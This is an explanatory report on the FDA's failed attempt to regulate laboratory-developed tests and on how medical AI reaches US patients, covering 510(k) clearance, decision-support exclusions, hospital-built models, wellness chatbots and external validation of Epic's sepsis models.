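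The laboratories could organise more easily than injured patients. Each could estimate what the rule would cost it, and hospital directors could name the tests they would lose. The patients, who often did not know that a test was at fault, were much less likely to write to the FDA. The law firm Akin reports in *FDA Finalizes LDT Regulation, with Significant Exceptions* (2024) that the agency received about 6,500 comments on its 2023 proposal and responded by exempting more tests, without changing the wording of the regulation itself.

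### Guidance and bills, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 the FDA published draft guidance that would have phased in regulation of LDTs over nine years. An agency uses guidance to tell companies how it intends to apply the law. Guidance is quicker to issue than a rule but has less legal force. In 2016, the House Appropriations Committee, which helps set the FDA's budget, directed the agency to stop trying to finalise the guidance and to work with Congress on a law instead.

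The FDA gave way in January 2017, when it released a discussion paper that summarised the comments it had received and said it would hold off on final guidance so that legislators could look for a solution. No court had ruled against the agency, and it had not withdrawn its claim to authority over the tests.

Members of Congress had been introducing bills on laboratory tests since at least 2006. The most important was the Verifying Accurate, Leading-Edge IVCT Development (VALID) Act, introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023. It would have put kits and LDTs into one new category, separate from other medical devices, with its own FDA rules. Supporters of the laboratories proposed the VITAL Act, which would have defined LDTs as professional healthcare activities under CLIA.

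The VALID Act came closest to passing in 2022. A Senate committee attached it to the bill renewing the fees that companies pay for FDA review, a bill Congress had to pass in some form. Congress left the act out of the final version and out of the spending law at the end of the year. The act was the FDA's most promising route because a new statute would have settled who had authority over LDTs.

The FDA's own department had meanwhile weakened the agency's legal position. In 2020, lawyers at the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a memo that questioned whether the FDA could regulate LDTs as devices, describing them as clinical laboratory services and not "goods or commodities". The next administration withdrew the department's policy on LDTs in November 2021, but the laboratories later attached the memo to their complaint. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *It's Official,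 FDA Drops Final Rule on LDTs*, FDA commissioner Robert Califf had said he would prefer legislation and had turned to a rule only because Congress did not act.

### The 2024 rule

The rule of May 6, 2024 added only ten words to the regulations. The FDA's definition of diagnostic products already described them as devices, and the new words were "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The rest of the rule was a plan to end the exemption in five stages.

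| Stage | Start | What the FDA would have expected of laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2025 | Reports of harm, corrections and recalls, and files on complaints |
| 2 | May 2026 | Registration, a list of tests, labelling, and rules for tests still under study |
| 3 | May 2027 | Quality systems for designing and making tests |
| 4 | November 2027 | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| 5 | May 2028 | Premarket review of moderate-risk tests and the few low-risk tests that need it |

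The order made sense because the FDA would have had two and a half years of harm reports and a list of tests on sale by the time the first applications arrived, so it could have concentrated on the worrying tests. The FDA also expected laboratories to report problems with their competitors' tests once they could see each other's performance data.

The concessions fell into several groups:

- **Exempt from all device requirements:** tests of the 1976 kind, which skilled staff perform by hand in a single laboratory with legally marketed components; tissue-matching tests for transplants; forensic tests; and tests that military and veterans' laboratories make and run.
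- **Exempt from premarket review only:** LDTs that New York State has approved.
- **Exempt from premarket review and most quality-system rules:** tests already on sale on May 6, 2024, unless the laboratory changed them significantly; tests for unmet needs within a healthcare system; and certain tests for rare blood types.

The blood-type concession shows how much detail the FDA went into. Red blood cells carry 360 recognised antigens, markers that can provoke a dangerous reaction if a patient receives the wrong blood. Manufacturers do not make a licensed test for every rare antigen, so a blood bank sometimes has to use its own. The agency exempted these tests where no alternative existed but refused to exempt DNA-based versions, because the DNA does not always match the antigens on the cell's surface.

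Academic medical centres had wanted an exemption for all their tests and did not get one. Many laboratories could still have kept offering most of their tests without ever applying for review. But with every concession, the FDA warned that selling a test without the required authorisation remained illegal and that it could act against any test at any time.

### Judge Jordan's opinion

Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, ruled that an LDT is not a "device" under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as "an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent", or a similar article, including its parts. The judge observed that every term on the list refers to a physical object, and earlier courts had also read "article" to mean a material thing. An LDT, he reasoned, is a service that professionals perform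 at a doctor's request.

The FDA had argued that the reagents and instruments in a laboratory together form a "test system", which is a device. The judge accused the agency of using its own terminology to blur the difference between articles that a company packages and sells, such as a COVID-19 test kit, and tools that laboratory staff bring together temporarily to do a job. An X-ray machine is a device, but a radiologist who reads the image is providing a service. A surgeon uses many devices to implant a pacemaker, but that does not make the operation a device. If it did, the judge reasoned, the FDA could regulate almost any medical procedure.

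Congress passed the original device provisions in 1938, a first law on clinical laboratories in 1967, the device amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. The judge took this sequence to mean that Congress saw safe devices and accurate laboratory work as separate problems. The House committee's report on the 1988 bill described two federal programmes that regulated laboratories, the 1967 law and Medicare, and did not mention the FDA. The committee also called for a "unified regulatory mechanism". The judge wrote that CLIA would have been largely pointless if the FDA had held the power to regulate laboratory tests since 1976.

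The FDA's long inaction also counted against it. The judge found that the agency had claimed no authority over laboratory tests as devices from 1976 until 1992. The FDA's theory implied that the whole laboratory sector "has been breaking the law for nearly fifty years" and, because violations of the device law can be crimes, that only the agency's forbearance had protected it from prosecution. The judge thought it implausible that Congress had intended this. The warnings that the FDA had attached to its concessions illustrated the point.

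The timing of the case also hurt the FDA. Since 1984, under the Chevron precedent, federal judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, even when they would have preferred another. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo in June 2024, less than eight weeks after the FDA published its rule. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. Papagiannopoulos suggests that the FDA might have won under the old approach.

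The FDA might have won if Chevron deference had still applied, but that is far from certain. Chevron helped an agency only where the law was unclear, and Judge Jordan held that the text, structure and history of the two statutes ruled out the FDA's reading. He would probably have reached the same result in 2023, before Loper Bright overturned Chevron. A judge who found "contrivance" or "apparatus" ambiguous would have had to defer to the FDA then, but would be free to disagree with it after Loper Bright.

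The laboratories made other arguments that the judge did not need to decide. One was that the FDA had acted arbitrarily, which would have required a close look at its evidence. Another relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The judge rejected the government's request to limit the ruling to the parties that had sued, and set the whole rule aside nationwide. Sending the rule back for a better explanation would have been useless, because no explanation could give the FDA authority it lacked.

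### The FDA's reading of the same law

The FDA maintained that it was regulating objects all along. It argued that a laboratory's test consists of reagents, instruments and other physical components that together produce a result from a sample, and that these are no less physical when the laboratory charges for the result instead of selling the components. It added that the law has no exception for devices that laboratories make. The government also cited a 1969 case about a paper disc that laboratories use to choose antibiotics, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress meant the law's coverage to be as broad as its wording.

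On this view, the court could apply CLIA to how laboratories perform tests and the device law to the tests' design, without either law overriding the other. The FDA also disputed the history, saying it had claimed authority over laboratory-made tests since 1977.

The FDA's strongest point is that identical tests are treated differently. Under the ruling, a vitamin D kit is a device but a hospital's own assay with the same chemistry is not, although the patient bears the same risk. The judge's distinction depends on whether a company packages and distributes the components. That is a reasonable way to define a product, but it has little to do with whether the test works.

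The judge's claim that the FDA's reading would make CLIA pointless is also open to doubt. Most laboratories run kits that the FDA has already reviewed, and CLIA still governs those laboratories' staff, quality control and inspections. It would have served that purpose even if the FDA had reviewed every LDT since 1976.

The FDA had more trouble explaining where its authority would stop. If tools become a device because people use them together to diagnose disease, a doctor's stethoscope, blood-pressure cuff and checklist might be a device too. The agency could answer that a test system is a defined set of tools that gives a defined kind of result, but the statute doesn't include that definition. It is also hard to explain why Congress said so little about the FDA's role. Legislators who wrote a detailed law for laboratories in 1988 would have had good reason to mention another regulator if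 they had thought there was one.

### Which obstacle stopped which attempt

The FDA faced weak evidence of harm, an industry organised around the exemption, and doubtful legal authority. These did not matter equally each time.

The 2014 guidance probably failed mainly because laboratories and hospitals had built services on the exemption and organised to defend it. They complained to Congress, and a committee with influence over the FDA's budget told the agency to stop. Lawyers already disagreed about the FDA's authority, but no judge had considered the question. The committee could have applied the same pressure even if the FDA had been certain of its legal position.

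Doubts about the FDA's authority cannot explain why the VALID Act failed in 2022, because Congress can grant that authority. The weak evidence of harm probably mattered more. Legislators had to weigh costs that hospitals in their districts could describe in detail against injuries that nobody had counted. The bill also had to compete for space in large legislative packages, which stops many proposals that a majority might support.

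The judge decided the 2025 case on the legal meaning of "device" and never ruled on the FDA's evidence, so a complete count of injured patients would not have changed the result. The FDA's concessions did not help in court either, because they had no bearing on that definition. They did answer the complaint that hospitals would lose their tests, and they may have spared the agency a worse fight in Congress.

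The exemption had made both of the other problems worse. It left the FDA without harm reports and let opponents treat the agency's early silence as a lack of authority. *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (Gonzalez, 2025) still refers to a "purported" policy of enforcement discretion. Gonzalez's firm represented the Association for Molecular Pathology, which held that the FDA never had anything to enforce.

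Waiting also made a rule harder to defend. If the FDA had issued a binding rule in 2014 instead of draft guidance, a judge would have reviewed it under Chevron, and fewer laboratories would have depended on the exemption. The agency chose guidance, the quicker option, but lost three years on it and then spent six more hoping Congress would pass a law.

### Since the ruling

The government did not appeal, and the FDA rescinded the rule on September 19, 2025. Papagiannopoulos thinks the judge's reasoning effectively closes off any new attempt under the current statute, whether by rule, guidance or enforcement. A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, so a later administration could try to persuade another judge to rule differently, but it would have to explain why the government did not appeal the first decision.

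The ruling leaves some uncertainty about which tests it covers. The judge described LDTs as tests that professionals develop, validate and perform within a single laboratory. Rubrum Advising's *A Court Vacates the LDT Rule, But Questions Remain for Test Developers* points out that many tests come from more complicated business arrangements, in which one company may design the test and another run it. Yale designed OvaSure, for example, and LabCorp sold it. The opinion does not settle whether the FDA still has some power over such tests.

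The FDA's authority over emergency tests is also uncertain. The agency never applied its exemption for LDTs to tests for declared emergencies such as COVID-19. But if an LDT is not a device in ordinary times, it is hard to see why it would become one in an epidemic. Laboratories could well raise this argument in the next emergency, when there will be little time to litigate it.

Representative Neal Dunn of Florida, a doctor, introduced the Enhancing CLIA Act on May 19, 2026. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), it was the first bill on diagnostic regulation since the ruling. Unlike the VALID Act, the bill would keep LDTs under CMS.

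Discoveries in Health Policy's *The Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026 (H.R. 8890)* (2026) reports that the bill would let laboratories judge the validity of their own tests, using many kinds of evidence. A laboratory could ask an outside body to confirm its findings, and the bill gives special status to the FDA, New York State and Medicare's MolDX programme. The College of American Pathologists' *New House bill targets LDT regulations* also describes outside review as optional, so no laboratory would need it before selling a test.

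The stronger parts of the bill apply after a test goes on sale. Laboratories would report errors to a central system, and regulators could examine a test's validity if they had cause for concern. A public database would contain information on each test's performance and validation, according to *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), from the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP). ASCP had backed the laboratories in court and says the bill would help innovation.

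A database and error reports would supply much of the information that the FDA lacked when it tried to prove harm. They would have helped with biotin, since regulators could have looked up which tests might be affected. They would have been less useful against a test like OvaSure, because the laboratory could still have sold it on the basis of its own mistaken figures until somebody noticed. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

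CMS could also act without a new law. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention requested information on modernising the CLIA rules, covering AI and the validation of LDTs, among other subjects. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Future of Lab Compliance* (2026) says the request could lead to the most significant update since Congress passed CLIA in 1988, but notes that it changes no requirement today. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS and CDC Open a Broad Review of CLIA Modernization* (2026) says the comments, due by September 14, may inform a later proposal. The rule that CMS proposed in October concerned the qualifications of laboratory directors, not the evidence behind tests.

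CMS would have some legal basis for requiring proof of clinical validity. Under CLIA, its standards are supposed to ensure that laboratories' results are "valid and reliable", and the agency could argue that a result is not valid if it reveals nothing about the patient. But in more than thirty years CMS has not read the law that way, and since Loper Bright it cannot count on a judge to defer to a new reading. It would also need expertise that its officials said in 2024 it lacked.

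## How medical AI reaches the market and what proof each route requires

Judge Jordan freed laboratories from FDA review in 2025 by treating their tests as services. Most medical AI is software that companies sell, and the FDA still regulates much of it as a device. But a lot of it reaches patients without good evidence that it works on them. Congress wrote some of these gaps in evidence into law, and only Congress can close those. The FDA left others open by choosing not to enforce its rules or not to ask for more evidence, and it could close them by changing its policy. Some products escape review because their makers do not describe them as medical.

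| Route | Evidence about patients before use | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation, mostly by 510(k) | Sometimes; equivalence to an older device can be enough | Statute, and the FDA's choices within it |
| Decision-support software for professionals | None that a regulator checks | Statute, and for some products the FDA's choice |
| Models a hospital builds for its own patients | None that a regulator checks | Unsettled: the FDA's choice if the models are devices, statute if they are not |
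| Wellness products and general chatbots | None | The maker's wording, and the FDA's choice for low-risk products |

### How an older device can stand in for clinical testing

Almost every AI device on the FDA's list reached it through 510(k) clearance. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 devices listed by August 2024. Of these, 877 had 510(k) clearance, 22 had gone through De Novo classification and only two had premarket approval.

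The older device that a 510(k) applicant cites is called the predicate, and the new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the applicant must show that it is still as safe and effective as the predicate. For example, a company with a program that outlines the heart on a CT scan can run it on stored scans and show that its outlines are as accurate as the predicate's. Doctors already use the predicate's outlines, so the FDA can accept that they could use the new ones in the same way, without a study that follows patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing.

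This avoids a lot of needless repetition when the predicate has good evidence behind it and the new device does the same job. But a predicate may itself have relied on an older one. If a program found 90% of lung nodules, and each of five successors found two percentage points fewer than the one before, the last would find only 80%, although no single drop looked serious. Reviewers can guard against this by also comparing a new device with earlier predicates, and many newer programs are better than their predicates. Windecker and colleagues note that the FDA's rules do not stop a company from citing a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

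The intended use also affects how much evidence a company needs. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, five FDA staff members (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) explain that many imaging devices enter the market with very general indications, such as producing images of the whole body. Laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality support these indications. The manufacturer generally does not have to show that doctors can find any particular disease in the images unless it wants to claim that they can.

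Their main example is a study of CT scans for cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers compared standard scans with lower-dose scans cleaned up by an AI program. They rated the AI images higher for quality (3.6 out of 5 against 3.4) but found only 136 of 161 tumours on them (84.5%), compared with 159 (98.8%) on the standard scans. Because the study changed both the radiation dose and the software, it cannot separate their effects. It does show that a good rating for image quality is weak evidence that doctors can use the image to find disease.

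### How many authorised devices had clinical evidence

Counts of authorised AI devices vary by source. The FDA's list had 1,247 in December 2025, about 94% of them with 510(k) clearance, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). Researchers who combined that list with a radiology catalogue the same month counted 1,357. In 2026 a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500.

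In a 2024 Nature Medicine paper, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues at the University of North Carolina found no clinical validation data for 226 (43%) of the 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022, according to MedTech Dive.

Windecker and colleagues found that FDA documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%), stated that none had been done for 218 (24%), and did not mention whether one had been done for 180 (20%). Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Only 145 of the studies had separate results for men and women.

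In radiology, most of the evidence concerns the software alone. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covered 717 devices with available documents. Only 56 had been tested with a person using the software, and 33 had been tested prospectively.

The newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, August 2026), linked 34 devices to registered trials. Twelve of these had posted results, and three had trials whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival, a stroke or quality of life.

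Three trials is probably an undercount, because the researchers found them through registration numbers in FDA documents and would have missed any that began after clearance. But even thirty trials would cover only about 2% of the devices. A fairer objection is that many of these products measure an organ or sharpen an image, and nobody could expect each one to lower the death rate by itself. Demanding a trial of clinical utility for all of them would be excessive, but it is much more reasonable to ask for a study of clinical validity, and many of the devices lack a published one.

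Devices without a clinical study seem to be recalled more often, although the evidence is thin. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other device features. Devices with missing information had a recall hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall hazard of software alone. There were only 43 recalls, and a fault has to be noticed before it can lead to one.

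An authorised AI device still gets more outside scrutiny than most LDTs. Researchers could count the missing studies only because the FDA keeps a public list of these devices and publishes summaries of the evidence.

The evidence gap in 510(k) comes mainly from statute. Congress made equivalence the standard and told the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence needed to judge it. But the FDA decides when a new feature calls for clinical data, and it chooses to accept very general indications for use. It could tighten both practices without a new law.

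### UpDoc and what the FDA cleared

McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software in which patients interact with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The FDA had cleared the product on December 23, 2025. The product described in FDA records is much narrower in scope than an AI doctor.

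FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A clinician enters the treatment plan, including the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, speaking or chatting. The software calculates the next dose from the plan. It cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

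The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's decision summary lists a "Conversation Service" as one part of the software but does not mention a language model.

The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator with keypad entry. UpDoc's evidence consisted of software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies, in which patients and clinicians showed they could carry out the critical tasks. Its summary states that "No clinical testing was performed."

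This is a sensible use of equivalence for the dose calculation, since both products apply a clinician's rule to glucose readings. But the conversation is new, and it can fail in ways a keypad cannot. A patient might say "one fifteen" and the app might record 150, which could lead to too much insulin. The usability studies could have revealed such errors if they were common, but the public record includes no error rate for speech or chat, and no evidence on whether patients who use the app control their diabetes better.

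The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new application, such as adding insulin products, languages or ways of entering data. The dosing logic must stay the same, and readings from a new source must match manual entries exactly. UpDoc had to agree on its standards with a reviewer in advance, whereas a laboratory that revises its own test chooses its own standards for the new version.

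Whether UpDoc was the first language model the FDA cleared depends on how the device is classified. After August 2026, the government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images. The agency may be classifying UpDoc by the function it reviewed, a dose calculator, while the company may be classifying it by the technology inside.

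### Decision support that Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 13, 2016 removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software that advises health care professionals is excluded if it meets all four of these criteria:

- **Input:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
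- **Content:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- **Purpose:** it supports or gives recommendations to a professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- **Reviewability:** it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

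None of the criteria directly addresses whether the recommendations are correct. Congress relied on the doctor to judge that. This works well for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline. When a model combines two hundred items from a patient's record, it works less well, because the doctor can see the items but cannot judge whether the model weighted each correctly.

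Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the agency's current interpretation. The FDA recommends that the maker tell doctors in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, what data it used and what its clinical studies found, but a maker may meet the reviewability criterion in another way. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device because doctors cannot see which information it uses, what drove its recommendation or whether the validation data were independent. A rival program with the same accuracy and full disclosure could be outside the FDA's authority. Its maker would not have to tell the agency that it was relying on the exclusion, so nobody has a list of such products.

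The FDA issued the revised guidance on January 6, 2026 and a slightly corrected version on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the statute.

The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA holds that a single specific output goes beyond supporting a professional's decision, so the software is a device. But the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted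 an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still expect the maker to comply. Decision support for patients and alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also remain under FDA oversight.

This is enforcement discretion again, but the FDA has written down some limits. The maker is still the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment beforehand, which was unusual for changes of this size. A future commissioner could reverse the policy just as quickly.

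Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued for a wide exclusion before the revision. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) warned that makers of electronic health records would leave out useful analysis to avoid review. The FDA had expressed concern in its 2022 guidance about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, especially in a hurry. Gottlieb thought the FDA should instead look at how the software presents its analysis, and not require premarket review for tools that only inform doctors.

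Gottlieb cited a study in which a chatbot reasoned better than the participating doctors, but doctors who could use it did not make significantly better decisions. Gottlieb said this was partly because the chatbot was separate from the patient's record. That may be right, but the result is also a reason to test doctors and software together, since the chatbot's score alone did not predict whether it would help doctors.

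The FDA's stricter interpretations may not survive a lawsuit. The agency treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a hurried doctor has no time to review the reasons for a recommendation. But the statute does not mention urgency, and since Loper Bright, a judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading. The FDA cannot abolish the exclusion itself, because it comes from statute, but it could end its leniency towards single recommendations at any time.

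### Models a hospital builds for itself

A hospital's own model, such as one that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight, is the closest match to an LDT. Suppose the data team trains it on 50,000 past admissions, tests it on 10,000 later ones and finds that it catches 80% of the patients who deteriorated. A committee of doctors approves it, and the following Monday it starts sending alerts to nurses, though nobody outside the hospital has seen the results.

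According to the FDA's guidance, software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration and alert staff is a device. But *Augmenting the Transplant Team With Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in organ transplantation, notes that a company selling a clinical AI tool generally needs FDA approval, while a hospital with a "home grown" one may not need it. The review's example is a model that a hospital uses for research, to sort patients by their risk of not taking their medicines. It is less clear whether a hospital needs approval to use its own model in routine care.

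The hospital has one advantage over a company because it tests the model on its own patients, with its own equipment and its own rate of disease. Its results may therefore be a better guide to local performance than those of a cleared product from elsewhere. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of internal checking of AI tools.

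But the law does not require that care. CLIA sets minimum standards for laboratories, and no comparable federal law sets them for a hospital's algorithm. The team that built the model may also decide whether it is good enough. A small hospital that copied the approach without the statisticians would face no more checks than a large one.

### Would the 2025 ruling protect a hospital's model?

Nobody appears to have asked a court this, so both sides would have to reason from an opinion about laboratories.

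The hospital could argue that its model is part of a service. Its staff develop, check and use the model inside one institution, for patients its doctors are treating, and the hospital does not package or sell it. The hospital could also compare a nurse who responds to an alert with the radiologist in Judge Jordan's opinion. And if a device must be a physical object, as the judge held, computer code is outside the definition even more clearly than a laboratory's reagents and instruments.

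The argument about physical objects probably goes too far. It would put all medical software outside the device definition, including programs sold to thousands of hospitals. It also fits badly with the Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress excluded some software from that definition but specifically denied the exclusion to software that analyses medical images. The exclusion would be pointless if no software counted as a device. The judge raised the same kind of objection against the FDA over CLIA.

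Congress has also passed no equivalent of CLIA for hospital algorithms, so the hospital would lose one of the laboratories' best arguments.

The FDA could also treat the model as separate from the care that staff provide with it. The judge described the radiologist's X-ray machine as a device, and it would presumably still be one if a hospital built it. Arnold & Porter takes a similar view of software inside an LDT, but suggests that the FDA may be doing little enforcement because it is wary of another lawsuit.

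The hospital would still have a defence that does not depend on the ruling. The duty to seek 510(k) clearance falls on companies that are about to put a device into commercial distribution, and a hospital that only uses its own model is not distributing it. This defence is probably stronger than the claim that the model is a service, but it would fail once the hospital licensed the model to others, because the model would then be a product on sale.

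If these models are devices, the FDA has chosen to leave the gap. It could announce at any time which models it wants to review, although it might have to go to court over the question of distribution. If they are not devices, only Congress could require proof, perhaps through a law for hospital software modeled on CLIA.

### Wellness products and general chatbots

The FDA does not regulate low-risk general wellness products, and it kept this policy when it replaced its 2019 guidance in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). Such a product must not be invasive, implanted or risky to its user, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the FDA will not focus on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet its criteria. The Cures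 Act separately excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the definition of a medical device.

How a maker describes a device can therefore determine how much proof the device needs. A company that sells a wristband for estimating blood pressure through the skin may not need FDA review if it advertises the wristband as a way to see how sleep and exercise affect the body. If it says the wristband detects high blood pressure, it needs clearance and evidence about accuracy. The sensor makes the same errors either way, and a user whose wristband shows 125 when the true figure is 150 may put off seeing a doctor.

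JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that functions, as well as claims and labels, can bring even a low-risk product under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decisions. But companies can plan around this. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness advice based on their data. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

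General chatbots show the problem more clearly, because the same program answers questions about cooking and chest pain. The FDA regards decision support for patients as a device, so a chatbot sold to tell patients whether their symptoms need treatment would be a device. A general chatbot can give the same person the same answer without being one, because its maker doesn't offer it for a particular medical purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, and cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health.

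According to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, 72% of physicians reported using AI in their practice in 2026, and much of that use involved consumer tools rather than validated medical devices. To stay outside FDA review, a company that sells decision-support software to doctors must let them examine the basis for its recommendations. The maker of a general chatbot doesn't have to do this, even when a doctor asks the chatbot the same question.

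Some developers do accept a medical purpose and the proof it requires. In Europe, a language-model tool called Prof. Valmed was certified as a medical device in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. Clinicians use it to search a curated collection of guidelines and published studies. In the United States, a developer with a medical claim may be able to postpone the proof. According to MedTech Dive, an FDA pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the telephone through an AI voice agent. The FDA chose to grant this exemption, so the agency can attach conditions or end it.

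The FDA has fewer options with general chatbots. It could disregard a disclaimer if a company advertised its chatbot for health questions. If the company makes no such claim, the agency would have to base its case on how people use the product, and by that standard a search engine could also be a medical device.

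## What happens to AI performance when it is tested in real use

Companies can sell most medical AI without a study that follows patients, so the first good evidence about a product often comes from outside researchers who test it once it is in use. Some products have done much worse in those tests than their developers' figures suggested, while others have matched them. A few have improved the work of doctors and other clinical staff, but researchers have had much more trouble showing that patients end up healthier.

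### The first Epic sepsis model

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis because prompt treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use electronic health records from the software company Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

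Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

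Epic disputed the study, whose results differed from its own partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on hospital billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called the codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one, when an alert would no longer help.

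Accuracy also varied from hospital to hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer, or several conditions at once. Across outside evaluations, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

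### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retune on data from their own past patients before using it. The company reported areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores the model produced in live use during 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures. The old model, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

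The results still differed a lot between sites. To compare them, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
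| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

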